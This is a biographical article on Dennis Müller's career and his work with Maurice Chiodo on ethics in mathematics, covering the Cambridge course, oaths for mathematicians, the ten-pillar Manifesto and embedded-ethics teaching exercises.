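# Dennis Müller: career and work on ethics in mathematics

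## Education, the Cambridge project and academic posts

Dennis Müller is a research associate at the University of Cologne's Institute of Mathematics Education. He works on Ethics in Mathematics, the study and teaching of ethical questions that arise in mathematical work. People in this small field study cases such as the financial models that failed in 2008, the mathematics behind mass surveillance, and the algorithms that courts use in sentencing. Müller is also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. He wrote most of his papers with Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at CSER. They began collaborating when Müller was an undergraduate.

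Müller studied mathematics at Bonn, Cambridge and RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany, and has a professional background in software development, according to his most recent biography, on the publisher's page for Chiodo, Müller and Shah's forthcoming *Embedding Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics Teaching*. It gives no dates for Bonn or the software work, and no employer's name. An older profile, CSER's *Dennis Müller*, adds that his undergraduate degree came from Cambridge. Neither mentions a degree from Bonn.

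Other researchers share his name, which complicates searches for his papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Dennis Müller 0007* to distinguish him from seven others, including a computer scientist at Erlangen. The *Dennis Müller* page on the MaRDI portal, a German mathematics database, mixes one of his articles with another person's physics papers on Feynman integrals.

### How the Cambridge course began

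Müller was at Cambridge from 2017 to 2020 as a mature-age undergraduate (in Britain, someone who starts a first degree at 21 or over). When he arrived, the ethics teaching there was about a year old. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the course notes, describes how it started.

In October 2015 Chiodo had just joined the Cambridge mathematics faculty as a postdoc and was teaching third-year students the theory of computation. He held two doctorates, from Cambridge and Melbourne, on problems in algebra and computability theory. After a lecture on the day of the faculty's careers event, he told the students they could go, but they all stayed, and he spoke for nine more minutes. He told them that mathematicians make powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. He also talked about how employers can pressure employees, and how to answer the argument "If you don't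 do it, someone else will".

The students applauded. Some wrote to thank him for the first serious discussion of ethics they had heard from anyone in the faculty, although he had never used the word "ethics". A week later, colleagues were asking him about the "25 minute talk" their students had described.

Chiodo had worried about such things for years. As an undergraduate he had learned the equation for nuclear diffusion and used it to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb, and he found it strange that the teaching didn't cover what the knowledge was for. The financial crisis of 2008 and the surveillance revelations of 2013 added to his worry. But when he suggested a seminar series to his colleagues, almost nobody was interested. The exception was Piers Bursill-Hall, who lectured on the history of mathematics at Cambridge for more than 40 years. They worked on the ideas together from 2016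 to 2019, and Chiodo gave the first lecture on 22 April 2016.

Students then founded the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society (the Society), which is independent of the university and has been the main host of the course. Because of this arrangement, the faculty had no say over the course's content and nobody gets credit for attending, though the faculty has a long tradition of optional courses without exams. There are eight lectures because a Cambridge term lasts eight weeks. Chiodo set no homework because students attended voluntarily and in their own time. He gave an early version in 2016 and 2017, rebuilt it in 2018, and has given the rebuilt course every autumn since, up to 2025, including two years online. In the Society's *Introduction to Ethics in Mathematics* (2025), the Society also hosts and chairs the weekly seminars, and Chiodo gives them.

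### What Müller contributed

Müller began contributing ideas to the lectures in 2017, his first year at Cambridge. He was the Society's acting president and vice-president in 2017–18 and its president in 2018–19. Müller (2022), in *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, lists guest speakers from 2017 to 2019, including the whistle-blowers Edward Snowden and William Binney, Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, the programmer Richard Stallman and the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Martin Hellman. He does not mention who invited them, so the series can't be credited to him personally.

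In the summer of 2018, Chiodo, Bursill-Hall and Müller hosted nine students, who looked up more case studies for the lectures. The course took its present form that summer.

Chiodo states in the course notes that he "designed and delivered all lectures", wrote the notes, and takes full responsibility for the content, so Müller was not a lecturer on the course. But Chiodo also thanks him, writing that the notes "would not have been possible" without Müller's input and crediting him with valuable discussions during and about the lectures from 2017 to 2020. So Müller was a close critic and a source of ideas, at first while still a student.

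It is mostly impossible to tell which ideas were Müller's, but at least one can be traced to him. In a 2018 text, which he cites in the later paper, he suggested that a teacher need not attack a student's definition of pure mathematics, even a misleading one, and could raise the ethical questions within that definition. This suits mathematics undergraduates with no training in philosophy, who might well walk out of an argument about what mathematics really is.

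Bursill-Hall's share is hard to measure too. *The case for embedding the study of ethics in mathematics*, an early account of the seminars by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, uses the plural throughout ("we developed entirely new content"). Chiodo's later statement that he designed all the lectures is slightly at odds with this. But he also writes that Bursill-Hall helped to shape all the early ideas and that the course would never have existed otherwise, so lectures Chiodo "designed" could still have drawn heavily on other people's thinking.

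An early joint article uses a similar plural. In *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement*, a short piece published in the newsletter *SIAM News* on 1 November 2018, Chiodo and Müller (2018) wrote of "having taught these issues for more than two years" at Cambridge. Müller had not yet arrived two years before that date, so the statement is true of Chiodo and the group around the course but is not evidence that Müller taught there.

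There is no account from Müller himself of why he got involved, only dates and the positions he held. Chiodo, by contrast, has told his own story in detail.

### The Project and its workshops

A second body, the Ethics in Mathematics Project (the Project), also grew out of the course. It is an academic group led by Chiodo that produces papers, tools and teaching material. Müller is a founding member, according to both of his biographies, and Chiodo describes him as a core contributor who has helped guide and carry out its work to the present.

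The sources give different founding dates for the Project. According to Chiodo's biography on the publisher's page and the similar one in CSER's *Maurice Chiodo*, he set it up in 2016. In the course notes, he says it was formed in the summer of 2018, but a few pages later he thanks Müller for work on its outputs since 2017, a year before that date.

The best evidence for when the Project began comes from a talk given at the time, *The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project launch*, by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019) on 3 April 2019. They explained in the abstract that the Project had come about through the Cambridge Teaching and Learning Innovation Fund, to prepare and spread resources for teaching ethics to mathematicians, and that it had been running for one year, which suggests it began in spring 2018. The earlier date probably arose because "the Project" has become a loose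 name for everything since the first lecture. The lectures and the Society date from 2016, and the Project as an organised group dates from 2018. The later date would also explain how Müller, who arrived in 2017, could be a founding member, and why a University of Cambridge biography describes Chiodo as co-founder rather than sole founder.

The Project's first year began with a conference in April 2018. Buell and Piercey (2019), in *Ethics in Mathematics*, a report for the magazine of the Mathematical Association of America, credit Chiodo, Bursill-Hall "and their students" with organising it. They name no students in that sentence. Müller held office in the Society at the time, so he may well have been one of them, but that is a guess. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall believed it was the first meeting of its kind. Most of the people they knew who had tried to teach or write about ethics in mathematics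 were "singletons", working alone in departments that ignored them or were sometimes openly hostile. The workshop was meant to bring them together.

The second workshop took place in April 2019, during Müller's year as president. Colin Rittberg, a philosopher of mathematics, spoke about epistemic injustice, which is roughly a wrong done to someone in their standing as a person who knows things. His example was the mathematician Olivia Caramello, who had tried to publish a theorem whose proof nobody had formally published. Her work was at first refused on the grounds that a small circle of experts already knew the result. Some participants who knew the case left the room before Rittberg began.

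Müller opened his 2022 paper with this episode. He attributed the quarrel partly to the subject, because Rittberg was asking pure mathematicians to look at power and culture in their own field, and partly to a disagreement about how to approach ethics. Some of those present leaned towards the Cambridge approach, while others favoured Mathematics for Social Justice, a movement that grew out of school teaching and focuses on inequality. Rittberg remembered the event fondly as "by far the most exciting conference I ever went to".

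The Project was noticed outside Cambridge. In *Mathematics and ethics*, Pritchard (2026) begins a list of developments in the field since 2015 with the Project and its two conferences. In the same passage, however, Pritchard takes the view that ethics in mathematics has only gone from a niche interest to "a slightly larger niche".

### Scholarships and the 2022 fellowship

Müller held a Reuben Scholarship throughout his time at Cambridge, from 2017 to 2020. He also had a stipend from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation from 2018 to 2024, which continued into his graduate studies. Both biographies call it the oldest and most prestigious body of its kind in Germany.

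Müller also held a 2022 fellowship in design and technology from FASPE, the Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics. According to CSER, he studied the role of German engineers in the Holocaust and the legal ethics of modern technology. He had already been working on the responsibilities of mathematicians for about five years when he took up the fellowship.

### Aachen and Cologne

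After Cambridge, Müller returned to Germany. His paper posted in February 2022 has an RWTH Aachen address, so he had moved there by then. For 2022 and 2023, dblp lists three works by him, all with Chiodo and one also with James Franklin.

No biography dates Müller's move from Aachen to Cologne, but his papers narrow it to a period of thirteen months. He was still a graduate student at Aachen, and already a research affiliate of CSER, when Chiodo and Müller (2024) posted *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics* in February 2024. *The Ethical Turn in Mathematics Education* (Müller, 2025), a long survey posted in March 2025, gives his address as the Institute of Mathematics Education in Cologne. A second paper from Cologne, *Towards a Critical Pragmatic Philosophy of Sustainable Mathematics Education* (Müller, 2025), followed in April, and he was still there when a journal published the survey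 in March 2026 (Müller, 2026).

His description of his research changed with his job. The older CSER profile lists ethics in mathematics and operations research, the mathematics of planning and decisions, with an interest in the risks of AI, modelling and finance. The newer biography lists "ethical and sustainable mathematics education" first, followed by statistical operations research. He wrote both of the spring 2025 papers alone, and both are about education. He also continued to work with Chiodo. The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society's reading list for autumn 2025 includes two new papers by the pair, one of them with Michael Meyer as third author. A professor of that name works at the Cologne institute.

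The limited, undated evidence available suggests that Müller had not finished a doctorate. His institute's staff list at the University of Cologne, headed *Mitarbeiterinnen und Mitarbeiter*, gives his name without the title "Dr.", while eleven colleagues in the same category have it. However, the list also omits the title for some of the professors. The publisher's page for the book gives the title "Dr" to his co-authors, Chiodo and Rehan Shah, but not to Müller.

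It is harder to tell whether Müller is working towards a doctorate. The phrase "graduate student" in the *Field Guide* and the CSER profile can mean a master's or doctoral student, and German universities hire research associates both before and after the doctorate. Neither biography mentions a thesis, a supervisor or a graduate degree from Aachen.

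## Papers on the responsibility of mathematicians

Müller began with the hardest case, pure mathematics, in a 2018 discussion paper he wrote alone, *Is There Ethics in Pure Mathematics?* An algorithm that helps a judge decide on a sentence can obviously do harm, but a theorem about prime numbers seems remote from anyone's interests. His advice to work within a student's own definition of pure mathematics dates from the same year. This position is modest, since nobody has to prove that theorems are political or that the student is wrong about mathematics. In 2023 he and Chiodo took a much stronger position.

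The paper is easy to confuse with Kossak's later *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025), which discusses a text by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, not Müller's.

### Eight questions for pandemic modellers

Müller's next paper on responsibility was about applied mathematics, where the harm is easier to see. In *Questions of Responsibility*, a September *SIAM News* article, Chiodo and Müller (2020) warned people modelling Covid-19 against believing that "any model is better than no model". A model can give decision-makers a false sense of security and skew the options they consider. They also asked who is responsible when politicians claim to be "led by science", but did not settle the question.

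Some of their advice came from helping other mathematicians with Covid models. They saw that teams which split a large problem into parts and worked on them separately consistently had trouble communicating, and they wanted some members to have the job of keeping the parts connected. Putting one person in charge of ethics was not enough in a large team, because there was too much to cover. They also wanted modellers to write down their reasoning, and suggested adapting "model cards", the short standard descriptions of a model and its limits used in AI development.

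The article ends with eight questions for modellers to keep asking themselves. They concern the origin of the data, the team's biases, the real-life downsides of the chosen objectives, documentation, whether anyone could explain or falsify the results, feedback loops, politics, and what to do when things go wrong, including whether the modeller has peers to talk to.

Nothing obliges a modeller to ask these questions. Doctors have traditionally taken on such an obligation by swearing the Hippocratic Oath, and several mathematicians have called for a similar oath, most recently Hannah Fry in 2019.

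### Why a medical oath is hard to carry over

In *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?*, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2022) tested the idea by going section by section through Louis Lasagna's 1964 version of the medical oath, which about a third of American medical schools use. James Franklin, of the University of New South Wales, had earlier created an ethics course for mathematicians there because university policy required one.

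Much of the wording of the doctors' oath can be adapted for mathematicians. Doctors promise to avoid overtreatment, and mathematicians could similarly promise not to over-model. Doctors also promise to admit ignorance and call in colleagues, and mathematicians too need to know when to ask for help, often from an expert outside mathematics.

Most of the difficulties with an oath for mathematicians come from the structure of the profession rather than the oath's wording. Doctors swear their oath on joining a profession that trains its members, sets standards and can expel them, so the oath is a short reminder of a large system. Mathematicians have hardly any such system. Many graduates become software engineers or analysts and stop calling themselves mathematicians, so it isn't clear who would swear the oath.

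Unlike a doctor, a mathematician also has no patient. Someone who works on a search engine has obligations to its users, the advertisers, the people who see the advertisements, and the employer. Their interests conflict, and there is no shared idea comparable to health that settles what counts as harm. The mathematician may never meet any of the millions of people affected by an algorithm, let alone ask them about its effects as a doctor can ask a patient about a treatment.

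There is a little evidence from the neighbouring field of operations research, where Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" in 2002. Only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009, which is not encouraging, though it could reflect poor publicity as much as a fault in oaths.

The authors found a better starting point in the law. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case about a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the court held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care to the woman who drank it, although she had no contract with him. The duty extends to anyone so closely affected that the manufacturer ought to have had them in mind. This partly makes up for the lack of a patient in mathematics. A modeller can owe a duty to people they have no personal relationship with if they could reasonably foresee what will happen to those people, and failing to think about it is no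 excuse.

Müller and his co-authors made four recommendations, in the order they thought people could carry them out most quickly and effectively:

1. Universities and companies that employ mathematicians should write ethics into their own mission statements.
2. Professional societies should call for ethics courses in every accredited mathematics degree, and encourage ethical questions in ordinary teaching.
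3. The societies should sponsor an international code of ethics that puts the public interest first and treats pure and applied work differently.
4. They should set up complaints procedures and publish their findings when they uphold an allegation.

Müller and colleagues acknowledged that a code of ethics can calm the public without changing anything. They cited evidence that having a code makes people think an organisation takes ethics seriously, but little evidence that reading one improves behaviour in the short term. They still thought a code could be useful in court, because nobody could then plead that they hadn't been told to be ethical. The complaints procedure was meant to add force, but a society that doesn't license anyone can only damage a person's reputation. A bank analyst who never joined the society would have little to fear from it. The later proposal to license developers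 of algorithms deals with this problem more directly.

In *Hippocratic Oaths for Mathematicians?* (2022), Colin Rittberg, the philosopher whose 2019 talk caused the walk-out in Cambridge, took a different approach but reached a compatible conclusion. He looked at empirical results on whether swearing an oath makes people behave better, and concluded that enforcing oaths is not currently a suitable way to make mathematicians act ethically. But he thought oaths could still offer "edifying narratives", or pictures of what acting well as a mathematician would look like.

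His paper is not a rebuttal. *Philosophia* received it on 10 December 2021, three days before Chiodo posted the preprint of *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?*, and the introduction to the published version cites Müller and his co-authors only in a list of people who want mathematicians to be aware of ethics. The two papers support each other fairly well, because one argues from the institutions that mathematics lacks and the other from what happens when people swear oaths. Müller and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. In 2024 Müller and Chiodo still thought that an oath "may be necessary" but would probably not be sufficient.

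### The Manifesto and its ten pillars

A procedure might work better than an oath if the oath is too short and has no system behind it. *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (Chiodo and Müller, 2023) sets out a process for a whole project, from the first idea to maintenance. It is written for managers as well as practitioners. CSER's page on the manifesto lists it as a tool for quantitative modelling, AI and machine learning.

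The process has ten headings, the "ten pillars", in roughly the order in which the problems come up:

1. **Deciding whether to begin.** Is this the right problem, and does it need mathematics at all?
2. **Diversity and perspectives.** Who on the team, or within reach of it, knows what the mathematicians don't?
3. **Handling data and information.** Does the team have permission to use the data, and did somebody obtain it ethically?
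4. **Data manipulation and inference.** What biases are in the data, and do the conclusions really follow from it?
5. **The mathematisation of the problem.** What should the model optimise, under which constraints, and what do those choices leave out?
6. **Communicating and documenting your work.** Can the people who need the results understand them, along with the assumptions behind them?
7. **Falsifiability and feedback loops.** How would anyone discover that the model is wrong, and does using it change the thing it measures?
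8. **Explainable and safe mathematics.** Can someone explain why the system gave a particular answer, and is it safe to rely on?
9. **Mathematical artefacts have politics.** Whose values and interests does the product serve?
10. **Emergency response strategies.** What will the team do when something goes wrong, beyond fixing the code?

Most of the pillars have counterparts in the eight pandemic questions. The first pillar is the clearest addition, because the 2020 questions were for people already building a model, even though the article containing them warned that a model might be worse than none.

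The oath paper contains a case that could illustrate the Manifesto, which has no worked example. Early in the pandemic, mathematicians modelling the spread of Covid in care homes for the elderly overestimated how well the homes were shielded from the surrounding society. They had not asked about this, no representative of the homes advised them, and their models failed to predict the coming outbreaks.

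Under the first pillar, the team would have to explain why a mathematical solution is appropriate and say whether it had considered a non-mathematical one. Telephoning twenty care homes might have been more useful than another month of modelling. The team failed most plainly on the second pillar. Someone who worked in a care home could have told them who went in and out each day.

The fifth pillar shows how the oversight gets into the mathematics. Suppose a simple model has one number for contact between residents and outsiders. If the modeller sets it close to zero, the residents stay safe in the model however many people fall ill outside, and careful calculation afterwards will not reveal the mistake. So the modeller has to explain where that number came from and how the forecast changes if it is ten times larger.

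Under the sixth pillar, the team would have to state the assumption where a minister or care-home manager would see it and could object. Under the seventh, it would have to name an observation that would refute the assumption, such as infections among staff, and say who is looking for it. Under the tenth, it would have to know who warns the homes if the forecast fails.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was. A team that believed the shielding worked could have answered several of these questions confidently and wrongly. The second pillar is the best protection because the modeller has to consult another person, whereas many of the others depend on the modeller's own imagination.

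The Manifesto's size is also a drawback. Each pillar has two to four tasks, each task has three to five key questions, and each question has three to five checkpoints, which makes 60 to 200 key questions and up to 1,000 checkpoints in total. A modeller could fit the eight questions of 2020 on a card, which is some advantage in an emergency.

Chiodo dates the published version, in the *Journal for Theoretical & Marginal Mathematics Education*, to August 2025. In the abstract, Chiodo and Müller (2025) call the pillars "tried-and-tested ideas" from nine years of work, which they have used in universities and industry. The abstract includes no results, so a reader can't tell from it whether teams that used the pillars did less harm.

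### Do all mathematical artefacts have politics?

The Manifesto included the ninth pillar without fully arguing for it. Two months later, Müller and Chiodo (2023) gave a full argument in *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics*. A mathematical artefact is anything that mathematical work produces, such as a model, an algorithm or a textbook exercise.

The title echoes a 1980 essay by Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, who argued that the design of a technical object can itself have political effects. His best-known example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island. By his account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept out poorer and Black New Yorkers who had no car. Such a bridge can go on excluding people long after its designer has died. Historians have disputed the story about Moses, but Winner's general argument doesn't depend on it.

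Müller and Chiodo started with examples. They listed 19 uses and effects of mathematics, including prediction, punishment, protection and fun. Among their cases are the misleading statistics that led British judges to wrongful convictions, and search engines whose systematic errors harm minorities. These establish that some mathematical artefacts have politics. No list could establish that all of them do, so for the general claim the authors turned to two assumptions, which they took from critical theory:

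- Politics is any action that affects someone, directly or indirectly, including that person's values or wishes.
- Every activity, by a human or a machine, is political in this sense.

Mathematicians choose the problem, the definitions and the route of a proof, even when every line follows from the one before. These choices reflect what somebody wants or values, so both the choices and the resulting mathematics are political. On this view, even "2+3=5" is political, because it uses a widely accepted notation and way of counting, while other cultures have used different ones.

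So the examples play no part in the general proof, and the assumption that every activity is political is already most of the conclusion. Müller and Chiodo defended this assumption as morally necessary, since otherwise people could do harm in areas where nobody judged them. That seems too broad a remedy, because one can hold every action open to moral judgement without calling it political. Winner also used "politics" more narrowly, to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. By his definition, calling a theorem political would require showing whom it empowers, and over whom.

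For pure mathematics there is also a gap between the activity and its product, which Müller had helped to point out. In the oath paper, he and his co-authors wrote that Pythagoras' Theorem "cannot have an ethics", because it is a proposition and not an action. The two papers are consistent only if the artefact is the theorem as somebody writes it down, teaches it or uses it. The reasons given for "2+3=5" all fit this reading, because they concern symbols and number systems, not the fact that two things and three things make five.

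Müller and his co-authors also made a stronger claim, that artefacts have politics beyond those of their makers. Their best example is the equation for how neutrons spread through uranium. Its solution showed that a bomb needed only an obtainable amount of the metal, and this knowledge changed the war effort before anyone had built a bomb. But that equation was about uranium from the start. Such an effect is much harder to find in the mathematician Reuben Hersh's example of someone who improves the value of a constant in a formula, quoted in *Defining "Ethical Mathematical Practice" Through Engagement with Discipline-Adjacent Practice Standards* (2024).

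The argument therefore works for pure mathematics as a human activity, if politics is defined very widely, but not for mathematical truths. Müller and Chiodo partly concede that they are claiming little under such a wide definition, calling their thesis both "extremely benign and radical". They used it mainly as a reason to put ethical questions into ordinary exercises.

### Persuading mathematicians

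Hersh thought in 1990 that pure research has very little ethical content. Chiodo and Müller answered in the *Field Guide*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2024, that ethical questions have since turned up in every area of mathematics. They wrote for research mathematicians, and argued that ethics meets the standards by which researchers choose a problem because it is interesting, tractable, non-trivial, well-defined and good. The paper gives each of these standards one page, so that a lecturer can hand out a single page for a five-minute discussion.

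Chiodo and Müller made the case for "interesting" partly with mathematics. Attempts to define fairness in algorithms have produced new mathematical measures of it, for individuals and for groups. They also used an encryption problem in which two people, Alice and Bob, share part of their keys, which lets an eavesdropper read messages sent to them. A mathematician can see this flaw when Alice and Bob can't, which raises the questions of whom the mathematician should tell and whether the answer changes if the eavesdropper works for the police, or for the police of a country that abuses human rights.

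Their case for "well-defined" is weaker. They compared ethical reasoning to deduction from axioms, where a utilitarian and a believer in universal duties start from different places and each reason carefully. Ethics is then well-defined once people have established what they care about, but that is mostly what they disagree about. A mathematician can study incompatible axioms side by side, while a modeller has to give the minister one forecast. To resolve such disagreements, they recommend seeking consensus with colleagues and other people involved, which is sensible but has little in common with deduction.

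Their terms "tractable" and "non-trivial" also conflict somewhat. They told readers that a few months of study would probably be enough to make a novel contribution, but also that many of the problems require a good grasp of mathematics, philosophy and sociology. Both claims could be true of a young field with many easy problems left, and the first is useful to tell a nervous beginner.

The *Field Guide* is more convincing on pure mathematics than the artefacts paper because it focuses on conduct. Its questions include whether a mathematician wrote a proof so that others can follow it or blurred a step to hide a problem, and who counts as the author if an AI system proves a theorem. A pure mathematician can take these questions seriously without first agreeing that "2+3=5" is political.

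## Teaching ethics to mathematics students and teachers

Müller expresses his own views most clearly in two papers on teaching that he wrote alone. In the 2022 paper, he asked how the Cambridge approach relates to Mathematics for Social Justice, the movement some participants had favoured at the 2019 workshop.

The two approaches are meant for different students. Mathematics for Social Justice has its roots in schools and draws on critical pedagogy, a tradition associated with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire that teaches people to recognise oppression and act against it. A teacher might use evictions as a case study in calculus to show students that they can use mathematics to improve society. The Cambridge lectures are for people with strong mathematical training, who already have more power than most, and mainly teach them to avoid doing harm.

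Some advocates of social justice question whether mathematics is the same across cultures. The Cambridge group accepts that people choose which theorems to pursue, but still regards a theorem as universal within a given system of logic and set theory.

Müller concluded that the approaches are complementary. He admitted that the Cambridge lectures only touch on diversity, inclusion and equity, and thought students should have other courses on these. His conclusion is convincing as advice to a department, which could teach both approaches. But they still conflict over universality, even though their audiences differ, and a student who took both courses would notice the conflict.

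Müller placed the philosopher Paul Ernest close to both camps. Ernest argues that mathematics does harm in three ways: its styles of thinking can be damaging when people apply them to human problems, its applications can be harmful, and learning it can hurt students, including some who succeed. Müller's paper later became a chapter in Ernest's *Ethics and Mathematics Education* (2024). The field is small, and Ernest also founded and edits the journal that published Müller's other paper.

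### The ethical turn

That other paper is Müller's long survey of 2025, which the journal published in 2026. It sets out to describe the "ethical turn" that Ernest had suggested was reaching mathematics education. Earlier "sociopolitical" research had looked mainly at groups and systems, for example at why schools fail certain students. The newer work deals more with individuals, for example with what a teacher owes a particular student. Müller saw it as an extension of the older research and declined to draw an exact line between the two.

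Müller found two overlapping aims in this literature, doing good and preventing harm. Some teachers want mathematics to empower students or prepare them for democracy, and one Italian project used geometry to teach teenagers about emotions. Others worry about doing harm. Yasmine Abtahi, who trained Indigenous mathematics teachers, asked whether she had harmed them by teaching Western mathematics. Müller classed the Cambridge work mostly as preventing harm to society. The difference matters in practice because a modeller can often prevent harm by refusing a project, but would have to find a better one to fulfil a duty to do good.

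Müller discussed three main foundations for these views:

- **Emmanuel Levinas.** For this French philosopher, responsibility to another person (the "Other") comes before any question of knowledge. A teacher who follows him would treat a student's confusion as a claim on the teacher first and a gap in the student's algebra second.
- **Non-Western thought.** Much of this comes from ethnomathematics, the study of how different cultures do mathematics. Abtahi, for instance, connected a line by the Persian poet Rumi with an Anishinaabe saying to think about her own conduct in class.
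- **Pragmatism.** Müller used the word broadly, for practical approaches as well as for the philosophical school. His main example is the Project, which gives mathematicians questions to ask and tries not to commit itself to one ethical theory.

Müller was fairly critical of this work, including his own side's. He observed that critical educators used Levinas to find new justifications for positions they already held. He also wrote that much of the Project's literature comes "from a position of privilege", because its authors don't have to worry about whether students pass mathematics.

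His proposals for training teachers draw on all three foundations. Teachers should know themselves and accept criticism, respect each student's worth and needs, and learn some history and philosophy of mathematics. They should understand what mathematics does in society, adapt their principles to a real classroom and look beyond their own culture. They also need the courage to challenge the usual ways of teaching and examining. Most of these are traits of character, and it is hard to see how a training college would teach or assess courage. Müller partly acknowledged this difficulty, writing that professional ethics probably achieves little without individual moral education. He also left open how much explicit ethics training teachers need.

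In his other 2025 paper, on sustainability, Müller tried to combine the two traditions under the name "critical pragmatism". He proposed three stages: building an ethical classroom culture, introducing ethnomathematics, and only then tackling complex sustainability problems.

### Levels of engagement

The Cambridge group needed a way to talk to mathematicians who think their subject has no ethics. In a 2018 discussion paper, *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement*, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall described levels ranging from 0 (denying that mathematics involves any ethics) to 4 (calling out other people's bad mathematics).

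Müller explained in 2022 why level 4 is so hard. Mathematicians tend to call a piece of work good if it has at least one of many virtues, such as depth, elegance or usefulness to other mathematics (the mathematician Terence Tao listed 21). By that definition, work is bad only if it has none of these virtues, which almost never happens with correct higher mathematics. A fast method for factoring large numbers would be superb mathematics, but it would break much of the encryption on the internet. Müller therefore wanted to separate "mathematically good" from "ethically good", because otherwise someone who calls a correct theorem bad will sound as if they have misunderstood it.

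*A useful ethics framework for mathematics teachers* (2022) adapted the levels for schools and added one for people who actively obstruct the subject. Lucy Rycroft-Smith and Darren Macey, both at Cambridge, wrote the chapter with Müller and Chiodo.

| Level | Mathematician | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Obstructs efforts to address ethics | Does so in the classroom |
| 0 | Believes there is no ethics in mathematics | Believes the same of teaching it |
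| 1 | Realises there are ethical issues | Realises this, but mostly stays silent |
| 2 | Speaks out to other mathematicians | Designs or adopts lessons that raise ethical issues |
| 3 | Takes a seat at the tables of power | Poses dilemmas in class and takes the subject to committees and associations |
| 4 | Calls out the bad mathematics of others | Objects to bad data and policies in education |

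The chapter also describes how each level affects learners. Pupils of a level 0 teacher may come to believe that mathematics can't do harm, which the authors think makes them more likely to cause harm. In one of the chapter's sample remarks, a teacher at level −1 asks, "Do you actually think algebra can kill people?"

Rycroft-Smith and colleagues wanted teachers to be able to use the framework whatever their ethical theory. But one of their examples of level 4 is a department that moves to mixed-attainment classes, which a conscientious teacher could oppose. Müller later called the levels "underspecified" for a similar reason. The levels measure how engaged someone is, so two people at level 4 could each be calling out the other.

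The top levels have since become more detailed. Slides from a 2023 talk at the Topos Institute distinguish sitting at the table of power from challenging those who sit there, and calling out non-mathematicians from calling out fellow mathematicians.

### An exercise with a drug in it

Embedded ethics puts ethical questions into ordinary exercises because students who hear about ethics in a separate lecture may still think it has nothing to do with their problem sheets. Computer science departments developed the approach first. Chiodo, Müller and Rehan Shah, who teaches mathematics and engineering at Queen Mary University of London, give more than 100 pages of such material in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2025), first posted in 2023. To write an exercise, they choose an area of mathematics, one or more of the ten pillars, and a political dimension, following the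 argument that mathematical artefacts have politics. They recommend spending five or ten minutes on ethics at various points rather than a single hour-long block.

One of their exercises on differential equations models an infectious disease. U is the uninfected population and I the infected population, on a scale where a healthy population settles at 1:

- dU/dt = U(1 − U − I) − βUI
- dI/dt = I(1 − U − I) + βUI − δI

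The first term in each line is ordinary growth, which slows as the total approaches 1. The infection rate β moves people from U to I, and the death rate δ removes infected people. Suppose β is 3/4 and δ is 3/5, and someone discovers a drug that lowers δ to 2/5. Should everybody get it?

The population settles where neither U nor I changes. With β = 3/4, the equations become:

- dU/dt = U(1 − U − 7I/4)
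- dI/dt = I(1 − δ − U/4 − I)

Without the drug, both brackets are zero when U + 7I/4 = 1 and U/4 + I = 2/5. The solution, U = 8/15 and I = 4/15, is stable. The total population is 4/5, and two-thirds of those people are healthy.

With the drug, the second condition becomes U/4 + I = 3/5. Solving the pair gives U = −4/45, which is impossible, so the two groups can't coexist. The population settles at U = 0 and I = 3/5. This state is stable because if a few uninfected people are added, their growth rate is 1 − (7/4)(3/5) = −1/20, so their numbers shrink back to zero.

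The drug therefore cuts the long-run population from 4/5 to 3/5 and leaves everyone infected. Deaths from the disease, δI, rise from 0.16 to 0.24 per unit of time. Infected people live longer, so they infect more people. A much better drug that lowered δ to 1/5 would return the population to 4/5, but everyone would still be infected.

The last question is whether the student would take the drug if they were ill. In the model answer, Chiodo and colleagues point out that a government might prefer the higher death rate, while a patient would almost certainly want the drug. Students can use the equations to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to decide whose interests should count. Chiodo also uses the problem in his first lecture, where he asks students to answer as a patient's parent, as head of the National Health Service and as prime minister.

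It is a good exercise because the ethical question depends on the mathematics. A student who skipped the algebra would assume that the drug saves lives overall. But the dilemma also depends heavily on the disease model, in which nobody recovers, the children of infected people are born infected, and the drug does not make patients less infectious. The drug also happens to bring δ very close to 3/7, the value at which the total population in the model is lowest. A student ought to challenge these assumptions before deciding to refuse anyone the drug. The model answer calls the disease model "simplistic" but is mostly about the dilemma.

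Another exercise deals with assumptions better. Police find a cup of tea at 40°C at 5 pm, and by 5.30 it has cooled to 30°C. If the room is at 20°C and the water was boiling, Newton's law of cooling gives 4 pm as the time someone made the tea. At 15°C the answer is about 3.48, and at 25°C about 4.16, which could make or break an alibi. The authors want students to notice that the police supplied the figure of 20°C and may be hoping for a conviction. (Their solution also suggests that the room might have been above 30°C, which can't be right if the tea cooled to 30°C.)

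The three authors are turning the collection into an open-access textbook, *Embedding Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics Teaching*, for first- and second-year university courses. It adds ideas for a separate lecture course and links to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The publisher's page lists the book, by Chiodo and colleagues, as forthcoming.

### Kossak's objections

Roman Kossak, a logician who retired from the City University of New York, read Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's 2018 paper and placed himself at level 0. He cares about ethics but doesn't think mathematics raises issues beyond those general ethics covers. Kossak became curious about the Project through remarks by the mathematician Alexandre Borovik in a 2025 article, *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics, revisited*. He criticizes Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's paper, not Müller's work.

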